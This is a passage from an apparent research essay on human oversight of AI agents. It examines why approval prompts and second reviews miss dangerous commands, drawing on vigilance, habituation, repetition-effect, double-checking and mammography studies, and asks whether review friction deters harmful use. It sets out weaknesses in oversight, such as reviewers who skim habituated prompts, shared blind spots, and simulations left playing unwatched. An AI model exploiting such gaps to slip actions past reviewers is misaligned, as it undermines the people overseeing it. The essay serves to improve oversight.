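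Mackworth's results apply most directly to someone who watches an agent run and has to decide when to step in, because his clock kept moving whether or not the observer noticed the jump. Permission prompts wait for an answer, and answering them is more like the Sustained Attention to Response Task, a laboratory test in which people respond to nearly everything and must hold back when a rare target appears.

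People tend to keep watch better when they control the pace, as reviewers can at an approval gate if nobody is hurrying them. High stakes may also help. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which the readers' ability to detect signs of cancer didn't decline over time. But they also point to declines in vigilance among drivers supervising automated cars and among military observers, so the problem isn't confined to the laboratory, though they describe one critic's view that it is largely a product of dull laboratory tasks that participants have no reason to care about.

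### Do decisions use up willpower?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users let their agents act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. It attributes this to decision fatigue, the idea that people make worse decisions after making many of them.

"Ego depletion", a popular explanation for decision fatigue, has a weak replication record, so it is a poor basis for claims about approval gates. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited store, which every act of will reduces. Researchers haven't settled what that store would consist of. Blood sugar was a natural candidate, but Hemmerich and colleagues mention studies in which low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. One proposed explanation is that glycogen reserves in the brain make up the shortfall, but this still needs testing.

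Users who switch off their prompts may have a simpler motive, which is that reviewing them isn't worth the time. At five seconds each, 300 prompts take 25 minutes, and most of them are for harmless commands, so even a rested user with plenty of willpower could decide to stop.

### Prompts that look alike

People habituate after very little repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped dramatically the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that. One theory is that the brain compares each new warning with a stored model of earlier ones and, if they match, relies on the model instead of looking closely.

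Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed the process over five consecutive workdays. Each day, the same 15 people lay in a scanner and rated the severity of warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Of the 40 warnings, half never changed in appearance and half rotated through four versions, one with a warning symbol, one with a red background and two with animations. Each warning appeared four times a day.

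The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including some that participants had never seen before. Tiredness should weaken responses to both new and old pictures, so comparing the two let the researchers distinguish tiredness from habituation. Responses to the repeated warnings weakened within each day and across the week. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

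A second experiment measured what people did. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store, unaware that the researchers ran the store. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules.

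| Warnings | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed appearance | 87% | 76% |

Students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, far fewer than a busy user of a coding agent sees. About a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so rarity doesn't explain the decline either. At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

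Habituation may not explain all of the fall. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have learned that ignoring warnings was fine. But the store assigned students to the two kinds of warning at random, so the warnings' appearance probably accounts for most of the 21-point difference at the end.

Habituation to routine prompts can also carry over to a dangerous one. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people answered the same dialogue box repeatedly until the researchers changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In another study, people remembered their responses to previous warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk was different. The prompts to create a folder and to run `terraform destroy` share a layout, so the developer may give both the same answer.

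Changing a prompt's appearance makes people look again at the same text. A red background might get the developer to read the line about removing duplicate resources, but she would still find it reasonable.

### When a good record stops being good evidence

Learned trust differs from habituation because it can be correct. If an agent has created hundreds of folders without a problem, studying its next request to create one is a waste of time. Some of what looks like fatigue in vigilance experiments may be the same adjustment to experience. In one theory that Hemmerich and colleagues review, people switch to less effortful ways of watching as they learn how rarely the target appears.

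A record with no reported problems can mean either that the agent made no harmful requests or that nobody noticed them. Suppose there are two kinds of agent. A careful one makes a harmful request 1 time in 1,000, and a careless one 1 time in 20. The developer doesn't know which kind she has and initially thinks they are equally likely. She approves 50 requests without studying them and sees no problems.

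If every harmful request caused trouble at once, 50 requests without trouble would be good evidence that her agent is careful. A careless agent would get through 50 requests without trouble only 7.7% of the time (0.95^50), and a careful one 95% of the time. The chance that hers is careless would fall from 50% to about 7%.

But suppose that only one harmful request in ten causes trouble she would have noticed by now. The others delete a backup she hasn't needed yet, or miscalculate a refund that nobody has claimed. A careless agent would then get through 50 requests without visible trouble 78% of the time (0.995^50), and the chance that her agent is careless would still be 44%. Her experience is the same as before, but here it should hardly have changed her mind.

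Checking reveals hidden faults, so as the developer checks less, she learns less about the agent from each day without apparent problems. Yet each such day may encourage her to check even less. She could break this cycle by fully checking a few randomly chosen requests, which would show her how often the agent goes wrong, whether or not the damage is visible.

A reviewer also makes a mistake when she extends her trust to a different kind of request. After seeing the agent create a thousand folders correctly, she has good reason to trust it with the next folder but almost none to trust it with `terraform destroy`, which she may never have seen it run. An agent's track record can go out of date too. Ordinary Terraform commands became dangerous for Alexey Grigorev when he moved to a new laptop without his state file, although neither he nor the agent had become less competent.

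### Reading the same thing again

Repetition can change what people believe as well as how closely they look. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes this result as remarkably robust, with replications for trivia, rumours, product claims and health information.

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found a similar change in moral judgement. In seven experiments with 3,301 people, participants judged a wrong less severely if they had already read a description of it. Repetition weakened their negative feelings about it, and weaker feelings went with milder judgements. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion.

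Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether this also happens in daily life. They texted 607 people five news headlines a day for 15 days. Some headlines appeared repeatedly and described invented misconduct by companies, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants then rated the invented headlines and new ones on scales from 0 to 100.

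| | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How unethical the conduct seemed | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| How true the headline seemed | 47.3 | 51.1 |

The effects were small, and each extra repetition added less than the one before. The researchers estimated that doubling the number of times a person saw a headline lowered its unethicality rating by about half a point. In laboratory studies with similar headlines, the overall reduction was about three points.

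The moral effect does seem to be real. It also appeared in supplementary experiments for Effron and Brady's *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, where each repetition came from a different news outlet (a reduction of 1.9 points) or a different social media user (3.1 points). Orchinik, Bhui and Rand's *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (2025) replicated a related finding that people condemn misinformation less after repeated exposure to it.

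None of these studies asked people to reread a plan that they had to approve. One experiment gives good reason to expect a weaker effect on belief in that setting. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repetition made statements seem truer to people who had first rated how interesting the statements were, but not to people who had first rated how truthful they were. A reviewer who properly judges a plan's claims on first reading may get similar protection, but one who skims the plan to see whether she likes the design may not.

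The developer could read the phrase "duplicate resources" in the first plan, in a revised plan and again in the prompt. By then it may feel like an established fact that the resources are duplicates, although all three mentions come from the same unchecked belief. It would help her to note at the first reading which claims she has verified and which she has only read.

The moral effect matters for a different sort of plan, such as an agent's proposal to email former students about a "last chance" discount that will be available all year. The developer might dislike this in the first draft and mind it slightly less by the fifth. A change as small as the one in the studies would alter her answer only if she was already close to approving. Judging the email by an explicit rule, such as whether each sentence is true, might remove the effect, as Effron's instruction to use reason did.

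### Losing the skill to check

People who hand work to a machine can lose, over months or years, the knowledge they need to review it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As an automated system does more, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the system is doing, and so is poorly prepared when they have to step in.

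A developer who relies on an agent can lose track of her system and, separately, lose the skill to understand it. If she hasn't followed the agent's work, she doesn't know the current state of her servers, but she can find out by reading the right files. If she has also forgotten how to interpret a state file, reading it won't be enough. A beginner who has always used an agent may never have learned how.

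Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities. They also mention early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between parts of the brain. That result suggests that the writers did less mental work at the time, but it doesn't establish that they had lost an ability. To measure lost skill directly, researchers would have to test people's unaided performance before they began using AI and again after months of use.

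If skill does fade through disuse, the remedy is practice. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise signs of fatigue and keep them skilled at the work they review. The developer, for example, might carry out a small migration by hand now and then.

### What a break restores

Rest is the most effective way to reduce the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which breaks at least partly restored attention. Offering rewards during a watch also improved performance, but only briefly.

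Rest reduces habituation but doesn't prevent it. In the scanner experiment by Vance and colleagues, people responded more strongly to warnings at the start of a day than at the end of the day before, but by the fifth day this recovery was no longer detectable in the brain. In the app store study, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app were roughly twice as high after a day or more without warnings, although this estimate is imprecise. The students had every night and two weekends off, yet the refusal rate among those who saw unchanging warnings still fell to 55% by the end.

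A break does not correct misplaced trust, because it gives the reviewer no new evidence about the agent. The effect of familiarity also lasts overnight, since participants in the study by Pillai and colleagues gave their ratings the day after the text messages stopped, or later. If reviewers regain lost skill, they do so through practice.

If the developer waits until morning to answer the `terraform destroy` prompt, she will probably read it more attentively. But she will still believe that the agent is reliable and that the resources are duplicates, and being rested will not prompt her to open the state file.

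## Does a second review catch what the first one missed?

If one review misses most dangers, a team could require a second, either by making the developer confirm `terraform destroy` twice or by having a colleague approve it as well. The second review helps less if it tends to miss the same dangers as the first.

### The arithmetic of looking again

Call the chance that one look misses a danger m. As with repeated viewings of simulated outcomes, if each look is a fresh, independent chance to notice the danger, the chance that at least one of k looks catches it is

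1 − m^k.

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the miss rate m is 0.864. If reviews were independent, two would catch 25% of dangerous commands, five would catch 52%, and it would take 16 to catch 90%.

Reviews can fail to be independent because of the danger or because of the reviewer. Suppose first that 70% of dangers are invisible to every reviewer, for example because the prompt leaves out the contents of a state file. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of all dangers then catch about 45% of the visible ones. A second review catches 45% of the visible dangers that the first one missed, which raises the total to 21%, and further reviews can't raise it above 30%.

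Suppose instead that 13.6% of people always catch the danger and everyone else never does. Asking the same person again then adds nothing, but asking a second person, picked at random, raises the catch rate to 25%, the same as if the two reviews were independent.

| Looks | All looks independent | 70% of dangers invisible to everyone | Same person, who always or never catches the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
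| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 52% | 29% | 13.6% |
| 16 | 90% | 30% | 13.6% |

Anthropic has data only for the first row, which is the same in every column. The other rows are illustrations. Each tester saw one dangerous command once, so we can't tell from the experiment which column is closest to the truth.

For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the chance that both miss is

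m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same dangers. In the example with invisible dangers it is about 0.37. A simpler test is to look only at the dangers that the first reviewer missed and ask what share of them the second one catches. If that share is well below the second reviewer's usual catch rate, the two have overlapping blind spots.

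Extra reviews also stop more safe proposals. If each reviewer independently refuses 3% of safe proposals and one refusal is enough to stop an action, two reviewers will stop almost 6% of them and 16 will stop 39%.

### Two nurses, one dose

For decades, hospitals have often required a second nurse to check the details before a child receives a medicine or any patient receives a particularly risky one.

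The evidence that double-checking prevents medication errors is limited. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether patients were harmed less. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse tells the second something that could influence the result.

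That distinction mattered a great deal in a large study at a children's hospital. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed it for 93.5% of them. But only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was primed, meaning the first nurse gave the second the answer, for example by asking "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

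Where the policy required a double check, doing one made no clear difference to the odds of an error. The estimated odds were 11% lower, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether checking independently works better.

Where the policy let nurses choose, they double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29% lower. They may have asked for a second check when something seemed wrong, which would have given both nurses a reason to look carefully. More careful nurses may also have asked for more checks, in which case the second check explains less of the reduction.

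Double checks also take a lot of time. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study in which errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medications with a single check to 2.12 with a double check. With that reduction, and at 6.4 minutes per check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. That much time may be justified for a drug that can kill at ten times the proper dose, but it is hard to justify for a vitamin.

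Even a conscientious person may skip most of a second check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors and hazards, the typical participant dealt correctly with six of the eight but completed only one of the seven items on the double-check list. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% completed each of the other items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why this happens, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove that anybody checked independently, and the same is true of an approval log with two names on it.

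The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, objected to Koyama and colleagues' conclusion. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it agreed that good studies are lacking but still recommended double checks for selected uses. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) mentions studies in community pharmacies where second checks found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, about half of them potentially significant. Those figures don't show how many errors both checkers missed, which is the number needed for the arithmetic.

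### Two readers, one mammogram

Breast screening provides some evidence about what two reviewers both miss. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram. Doctors learn about some of the cancers both readers missed because they appear before the next screening is due. These are called interval cancers.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screenings. Two readers examined each one without seeing the other's decision, and the woman went for further tests if either was suspicious. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Six more were found because a supervisor re-examined images that the radiographers had marked as suspicious, and 162 appeared later as interval cancers.

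The first reader caught 616 of 866 known cancers, or 71%, and missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. If the second reader had been as good as the first and the two readers' misses had been independent, the second would have caught 71% of the 250, or about 178.

Part of the gap exists because some of the cancers were impossible to see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss interval cancers. Even with hindsight, the radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 68.9% of them. If the same share of the Dutch interval cancers had been invisible, the first reader would have missed about 138 visible cancers, and the second would have caught 59% of those. That is still below the 82% expected if the two readers'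 misses were independent, so some visible cancers are evidently hard for everyone to detect.

These readers had an easier task in one way than the developer's colleague would have, because the screening image shows everything there is to see, while the developer's prompt leaves out the file that makes the command dangerous.

The second reader also raised more false alarms for each cancer found. Of the women whom only the second reader sent for tests, 82 had cancer and 530 did not, or about six and a half false alarms per cancer. The first reader raised fewer than four per cancer. The invasive cancers that the second reader added were more often low-grade. Coolen and colleagues still favour double reading, though they acknowledge that some small cancers might never have caused the woman any trouble.

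*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports a similar pattern in Norway, from 487,118 screenings. For 23% of the cancers that screening detected, only one of the two readers had flagged a problem, so the second opinion was clearly useful. But for 735 of the 911 interval cancers, both readers had judged the screening normal. In another 117 cases, the programme dismissed a suspicion at the time of screening. A second reviewer's objection helps little if a discussion then overrules it, though some of those suspicions may have concerned a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast.

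### Does a partner make people relax?

Two people can also make the same mistake because they both trust the same machine. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, using automated aids that sometimes failed. The crews were just as likely to overlook a problem that the automation hadn't reported, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they overlooked unreported problems.

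Crew members who work side by side can see what each other is doing, so studying them is a poor way to test independent review. Their situation is a fair model of two colleagues who look at an agent's request on the same screen and agree that it seems fine.

A second reviewer may also make the first less careful. The paper on oncology nurses cites the concern that double-checking "diffuses responsibility", so that each person feels less answerable for the result. Coolen and colleagues estimated what a single radiologist would find from the first reader's findings in a two-reader system, but they couldn't be sure that radiologists would read the same way without "the safety net of a second reader". If radiologists would be more careful alone, the gain from adding a second reader is smaller than the 82 extra cancers.

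None of these studies measured how much the first reviewer relaxes, but Lijo's model of a worker who checks an AI's drafts gives an idea of how large the effect could be. When 2% of the drafts contain an error, the worker's best strategy is to spend 4.3 minutes checking each one, which catches 58% of the errors.

We also assume that a second reviewer catches half of the errors the first one misses, and that a repair takes ten minutes whoever finds the error.

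a. A miss now costs 305 minutes on average instead of 600, because half of the misses cost only ten.

b. The error rate below which checking isn't worth her time doubles, from about 0.85% to 1.7%.

c. Her best checking time falls from 4.3 minutes to about 50 seconds, and she catches 15% of the errors.

d. The second reviewer catches half of the remaining 85%, or about 42%. Together they catch 58%, which is exactly what she caught alone.

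In this case the second review saves the first reviewer three and a half minutes per draft and catches no additional errors.

The first reviewer's relaxation fully cancels the benefit of adding a second reviewer only if she was checking enough beforehand. When the error rate is 1%, she catches only 15% of errors on her own. With the same second reviewer behind her, she stops checking altogether, but the pair still catch 50%. People who approve permission prompts probably check little already, so relaxation is a weaker objection to adding a second reviewer there, provided that he actually checks.

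A second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed. If the first reviewer checks as carefully as she would alone, the drafts she passes on have an error rate of 0.85%. That is exactly her threshold for checking, so a second reviewer with the same speed and stakes would gain nothing by checking them again.

### The two-person rule in European law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires two people to confirm one kind of AI output, identifications made by remote biometric systems. *Recital 17*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes these systems as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as images of faces with a database. The European Commission gives the example of software that matches a face from a security camera against pictures collected from the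 internet. A camera at a stadium gate that checks people as they step in front of it doesn't count, because they are taking an active part.

The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits users of such a system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a mistaken identification can lead to someone losing their liberty.

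Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The word "separately" is promising, given what happened to double-checking in the children's hospital. But the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's decision, or require the two to use different evidence. Suppose the software matches a blurred image of a shoplifter to the wrong man. Two trained people could compare the same two photographs in separate rooms and both confirm the match. The second confirmation would be worth much more if one of them had to find out where the man was at the time of the theft.

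Article 14(5) would not require a second person to review `terraform destroy`. An organisation that wanted one would have to write its own rule and still decide what the second person sees and does.

### Making the second look different

Asking the same person again is the weakest form of repeated review. Patient Safety Solutions notes that people struggle to spot their own errors, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what they already believe. Rereading can also make an unchecked claim feel truer. If the developer has to confirm her command twice, she will bring the same belief about duplicates to both prompts, while a second person might not share it.

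It also seems sensible to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, though the evidence isn't clear-cut. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England, where the second reader could see the first reader's decision in some cases but not in others. Seeing that the first reader wanted further tests evidently made the second more likely to agree. At a woman's first screening, the second reader agreed with such decisions 74.7% of the time when they were visible and 69.8% when they were hidden.

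Seeing an all-clear had no such effect. When the first reader had passed the image, the second reader asked for tests about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see that decision. This comparison is more relevant to an approval gate, where the first reviewer nearly always approves. The number of cancers found was also about the same.

The English readers weren't assigned to the two conditions at random. First readers also asked for fewer tests in the cases where the second reader couldn't see their decision, and hiding it can't have caused that difference because they had already decided. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite does support hiding the decision. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could, but hiding it also led to more unnecessary biopsies. Hiding the decision takes little work in software,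 but the software has to enforce it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British reporting systems let second readers look up the first reader's decision.

The most encouraging results come from adding a reviewer that works in a different way. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, one group had standard double reading by two radiologists. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, two read those with a high score, and all of them could see what the AI had marked. Earlier results showed that screening detected more cancers in the AI-supported group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) now reports what each method missed.

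| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, and the trial was mainly meant to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. The higher detection rate is harder to dismiss, especially since false alarms did not increase. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. For most women, then, replacing the second radiologist with a different kind of reader did no harm and probably helped.

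The radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's marks, so the study did not test independent verdicts. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without knowing the AI's score. A high score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. This approach did better than conventional reading.

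An AI system can find some cancers on mammograms that radiologists have cleared. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a system marked the correct location in 16 of 46 interval cancers (35%). In another 11, it gave a raised risk score but marked the wrong location. Because every woman in the sample had cancer, the result doesn't show how many healthy women the system would have flagged.

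Different methods can still share blind spots. If Anthropic's testers and its classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only six. Both a person and a program may well miss a command whose wording looks harmless.

A second review of `terraform destroy` would help most if it used evidence the first review did not. A colleague who reads the same prompt and plan has no more information than the developer had. If the developer instead asks him to list everything the command will delete, without telling him what she expects, he will have to open the state file, and his list will include the live database.

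## Do extra review steps put off frivolous or harmful use?

Extra review might reduce risk even if nobody spots a danger, because some users will drop a request when approving the plan takes long enough. It would be good if the shopper who wants accounts on fifty sites gave up for this reason.

### What an hour of review screens out

Suppose a company requires users to watch 20 simulated outcomes of every plan, at three minutes each, before its agent may act. In a simple model, a user goes ahead if

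B > C,

where B is what the request is worth to her and C is the time and effort of the review. Here C is 60 minutes of her time.

| Request | Worth to the user | Who could be hurt | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accounts on fifty shopping sites | 15 minutes | The user | She gives up |
| Repair the school's enrolment form | 40 minutes | Almost nobody | She gives up |
| Move the school's website | Two days | The user and her students | She goes ahead |
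| Wipe a former employer's systems | More than a day | The employer | He goes ahead |

The rule deters the shopper, but it also discourages the form repair, which was useful and nearly harmless. An hour of review screens requests by how much the user wants them, which has little to do with how risky they are. The developer sits through the videos because the move is worth two days of her time. If the simulations start from her mistaken belief about the state file, they won't reveal the problem.

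The dismissed administrator goes ahead too. He doesn't bear his former employer's loss, and if he wants revenge, that loss is part of B. The videos may even help him, since 20 simulated outcomes could show him which backups would survive.

Screening by time can also leave a more dangerous mix of requests. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and worth ten hours on average to the people who make them, while the other 9,990 are ordinary and worth 30 minutes on average. If the values in each group follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, then 13.5% of ordinary requests (e^(−60/30)) and 90% of harmful ones (e^(−60/600)) are worth more than an hour.

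| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests that go ahead | 9,990 | 1,352 |
| Harmful requests that go ahead | 10 | 9 |
| Harmful share of the total | 0.1% | 0.66% |
| Value of ordinary requests to users, minus viewing time | 4,995 hours | 676 hours |

The rule stops one harmful request, but ordinary users lose about 4,300 hours, partly from requests they drop and partly from time spent watching. Some of the dropped requests were frivolous, and dropping those may be a benefit. Leaving aside the harmful request, the rule has a net benefit in this example only if the dropped ordinary requests would each have done more than 30 minutes' worth of damage on average.

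### Videos can play unwatched

In the model, the review takes an hour of the user's own time, but in practice she may be free to do other things during that hour. The developer can start the videos and go to lunch. If the software lets her open all 20 at once, they finish in three minutes. C then falls to a few clicks plus the inconvenience of the delay, which is very small if the request isn't urgent. The shopper could leave the videos running overnight and have her fifty accounts by morning. The company's records would show a complete review each time.

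*Who Thinks First?* (2026) makes a similar point about tools that delay AI help so that people think for themselves first. If the delay is valuable because it gives people time to think, a fixed wait is an imperfect sign that they have done so. The paper's design, Engage-to-Unlock, instead releases the AI's abilities gradually as the user engages with the task.

A company could do something similar by asking a question after each simulated outcome. This would make the shopper spend real effort, and it might help the developer pay attention. It probably wouldn't stop the administrator, who could answer the questions as well as anyone.

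### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether repeated plan review makes people drop frivolous or harmful requests to an AI system. The closest studies examine how to supervise work that someone has already decided to request. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions that an agent proposed, using one of four approval screens. The experiment tested which screen led to better decisions. The study supplied the requests, so it couldn't show whether review would have made the volunteers abandon requests of their own. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirmation during a task with confirmation at the end.

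A direct test would randomly assign users of a working agent to different amounts of required review. It would record which requests they dropped, how much they had wanted each one, and how many people got around the review. Without such a test, any conclusion about whether plan review deters frivolous or harmful use is inferred from other kinds of friction.

### Do waits and clicks reduce use?

Waiting makes people use AI less. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. They looked at answers that took longer than usual for their length and model, often because the company running the model was busy.

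On average, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question. This share barely varied across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. Chen and colleagues also found that slow replies made people less likely to continue everyday ChatGPT conversations.

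If a wait of under two minutes deters roughly one in six follow-up questions, an hour of compulsory viewing would probably deter many more requests. But nobody recorded whether the lost questions were frivolous, and some visitors with important questions may have left because they were short of time.

A single extra click can reduce use if it comes with a reason not to bother. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and let them ask a language model for its answer. Some participants had to click a second time to confirm that they wanted the model's answer in subjects where they had done better than the model in a warm-up quiz. The confirmation message compared the two scores.

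These participants consulted the model less often, and their accuracy did not measurably change. They also consulted it less in biology, where nobody had to click twice. Collins and colleagues suggest that the messages in other subjects lowered people's opinion of the model or raised their opinion of themselves. Because the second click always came with the message, the experiment can't show how much either would have reduced use alone. It also can't show whether people gave up help they needed.

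Browser warnings are better evidence of what extra clicks do when they give the user no new information. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some were about sites that spread malware or tried to steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity. Users could bypass any of them, but the number of clicks it took varied.

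| Warning | Clicks needed in Firefox | Share who continued | Clicks needed in Chrome | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 1 | 7.2% | 2 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 1 | 9.1% | 2 | 18.0% |
| SSL | 3 | 33.0% | 1 | 70.2% |

For the first two warnings, more people continued in the browser that required more clicks. For SSL warnings, fewer did, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that clicks were the cause. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last dialog clicked through that as well. Chrome also did not allow anyone past SSL warnings on some important sites, where people might have been more careful, so its figure excludes those cases.

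Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that once they have decided to continue, another click rarely changes their minds. They advise designers not to rely on extra clicks to deter people. But their study wasn't designed to test this, and the browsers' warnings were worded differently and their users may have differed too. They also say that extra clicks might work if they are difficult enough. An hour of videos may well be difficult enough, but a second "Are you sure?" probably isn't.

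Like plan review, a browser warning interrupts people on the way to something they want but lets them continue. Warnings about malicious software and phishing stopped more than three quarters of attempted visits, and they were almost always right. Compulsory review of every plan would mostly interrupt people doing nothing dangerous, so it lacks the record of accuracy that gives people reason to take a warning seriously.

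Technical users, including many who use coding agents, may also be harder to put off. Among Firefox users, 8.9% on Windows continued past a phishing warning, compared with 34.8% on Linux, which is popular with programmers.

People can also heed a warning without understanding it. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes later research in which many more people made the safe choice when the design visually promoted it, though relatively few understood the text. That result is good enough for deterrence, but it wouldn't be for a reviewer, who has to understand a plan to judge it.

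### When the wish passes

In the simple model, the value of a request is fixed, but people sometimes want something for only a few minutes. They may also care more about harm to others once they have stopped to think. In either case, a pause can change the decision even if it causes almost no inconvenience.

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested such a pause on Twitter. Over six weeks, 219,052 users wrote at least one reply that a program rated as offensive. Before the reply was posted, a random half of them saw a prompt that showed the text and let them send, edit or delete it.

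The users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, edited 22% and dropped 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were about as offensive as before and 3 were more offensive. Some users had only put asterisks in a swear word.

The group that received prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other group, but about as many replies overall. Unlike an hour of compulsory viewing, the prompts reduced offensive replies without discouraging people from taking part, because they appeared only when the program had flagged a reply as offensive. Before the experiment, human raters checked a sample of flagged replies and agreed with the program 95% of the time.

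A single click takes too little effort to explain the result, so second thoughts probably explain it better. Even people who often wrote offensive replies sometimes reconsidered. Those who went on to receive five or more prompts dropped 11% of their replies at the first prompt, the same share as people who received only one. The effect weakened as the prompts became familiar, as happens with other warnings. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

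This resembles plan review in that users saw their own action before it took effect, and the harm would have fallen on somebody else. But an offensive reply takes seconds to write and is often written in anger. Asking an agent to carry out a long plan usually takes more thought, so there may be less impulse for a pause to interrupt.

### A delay of several days

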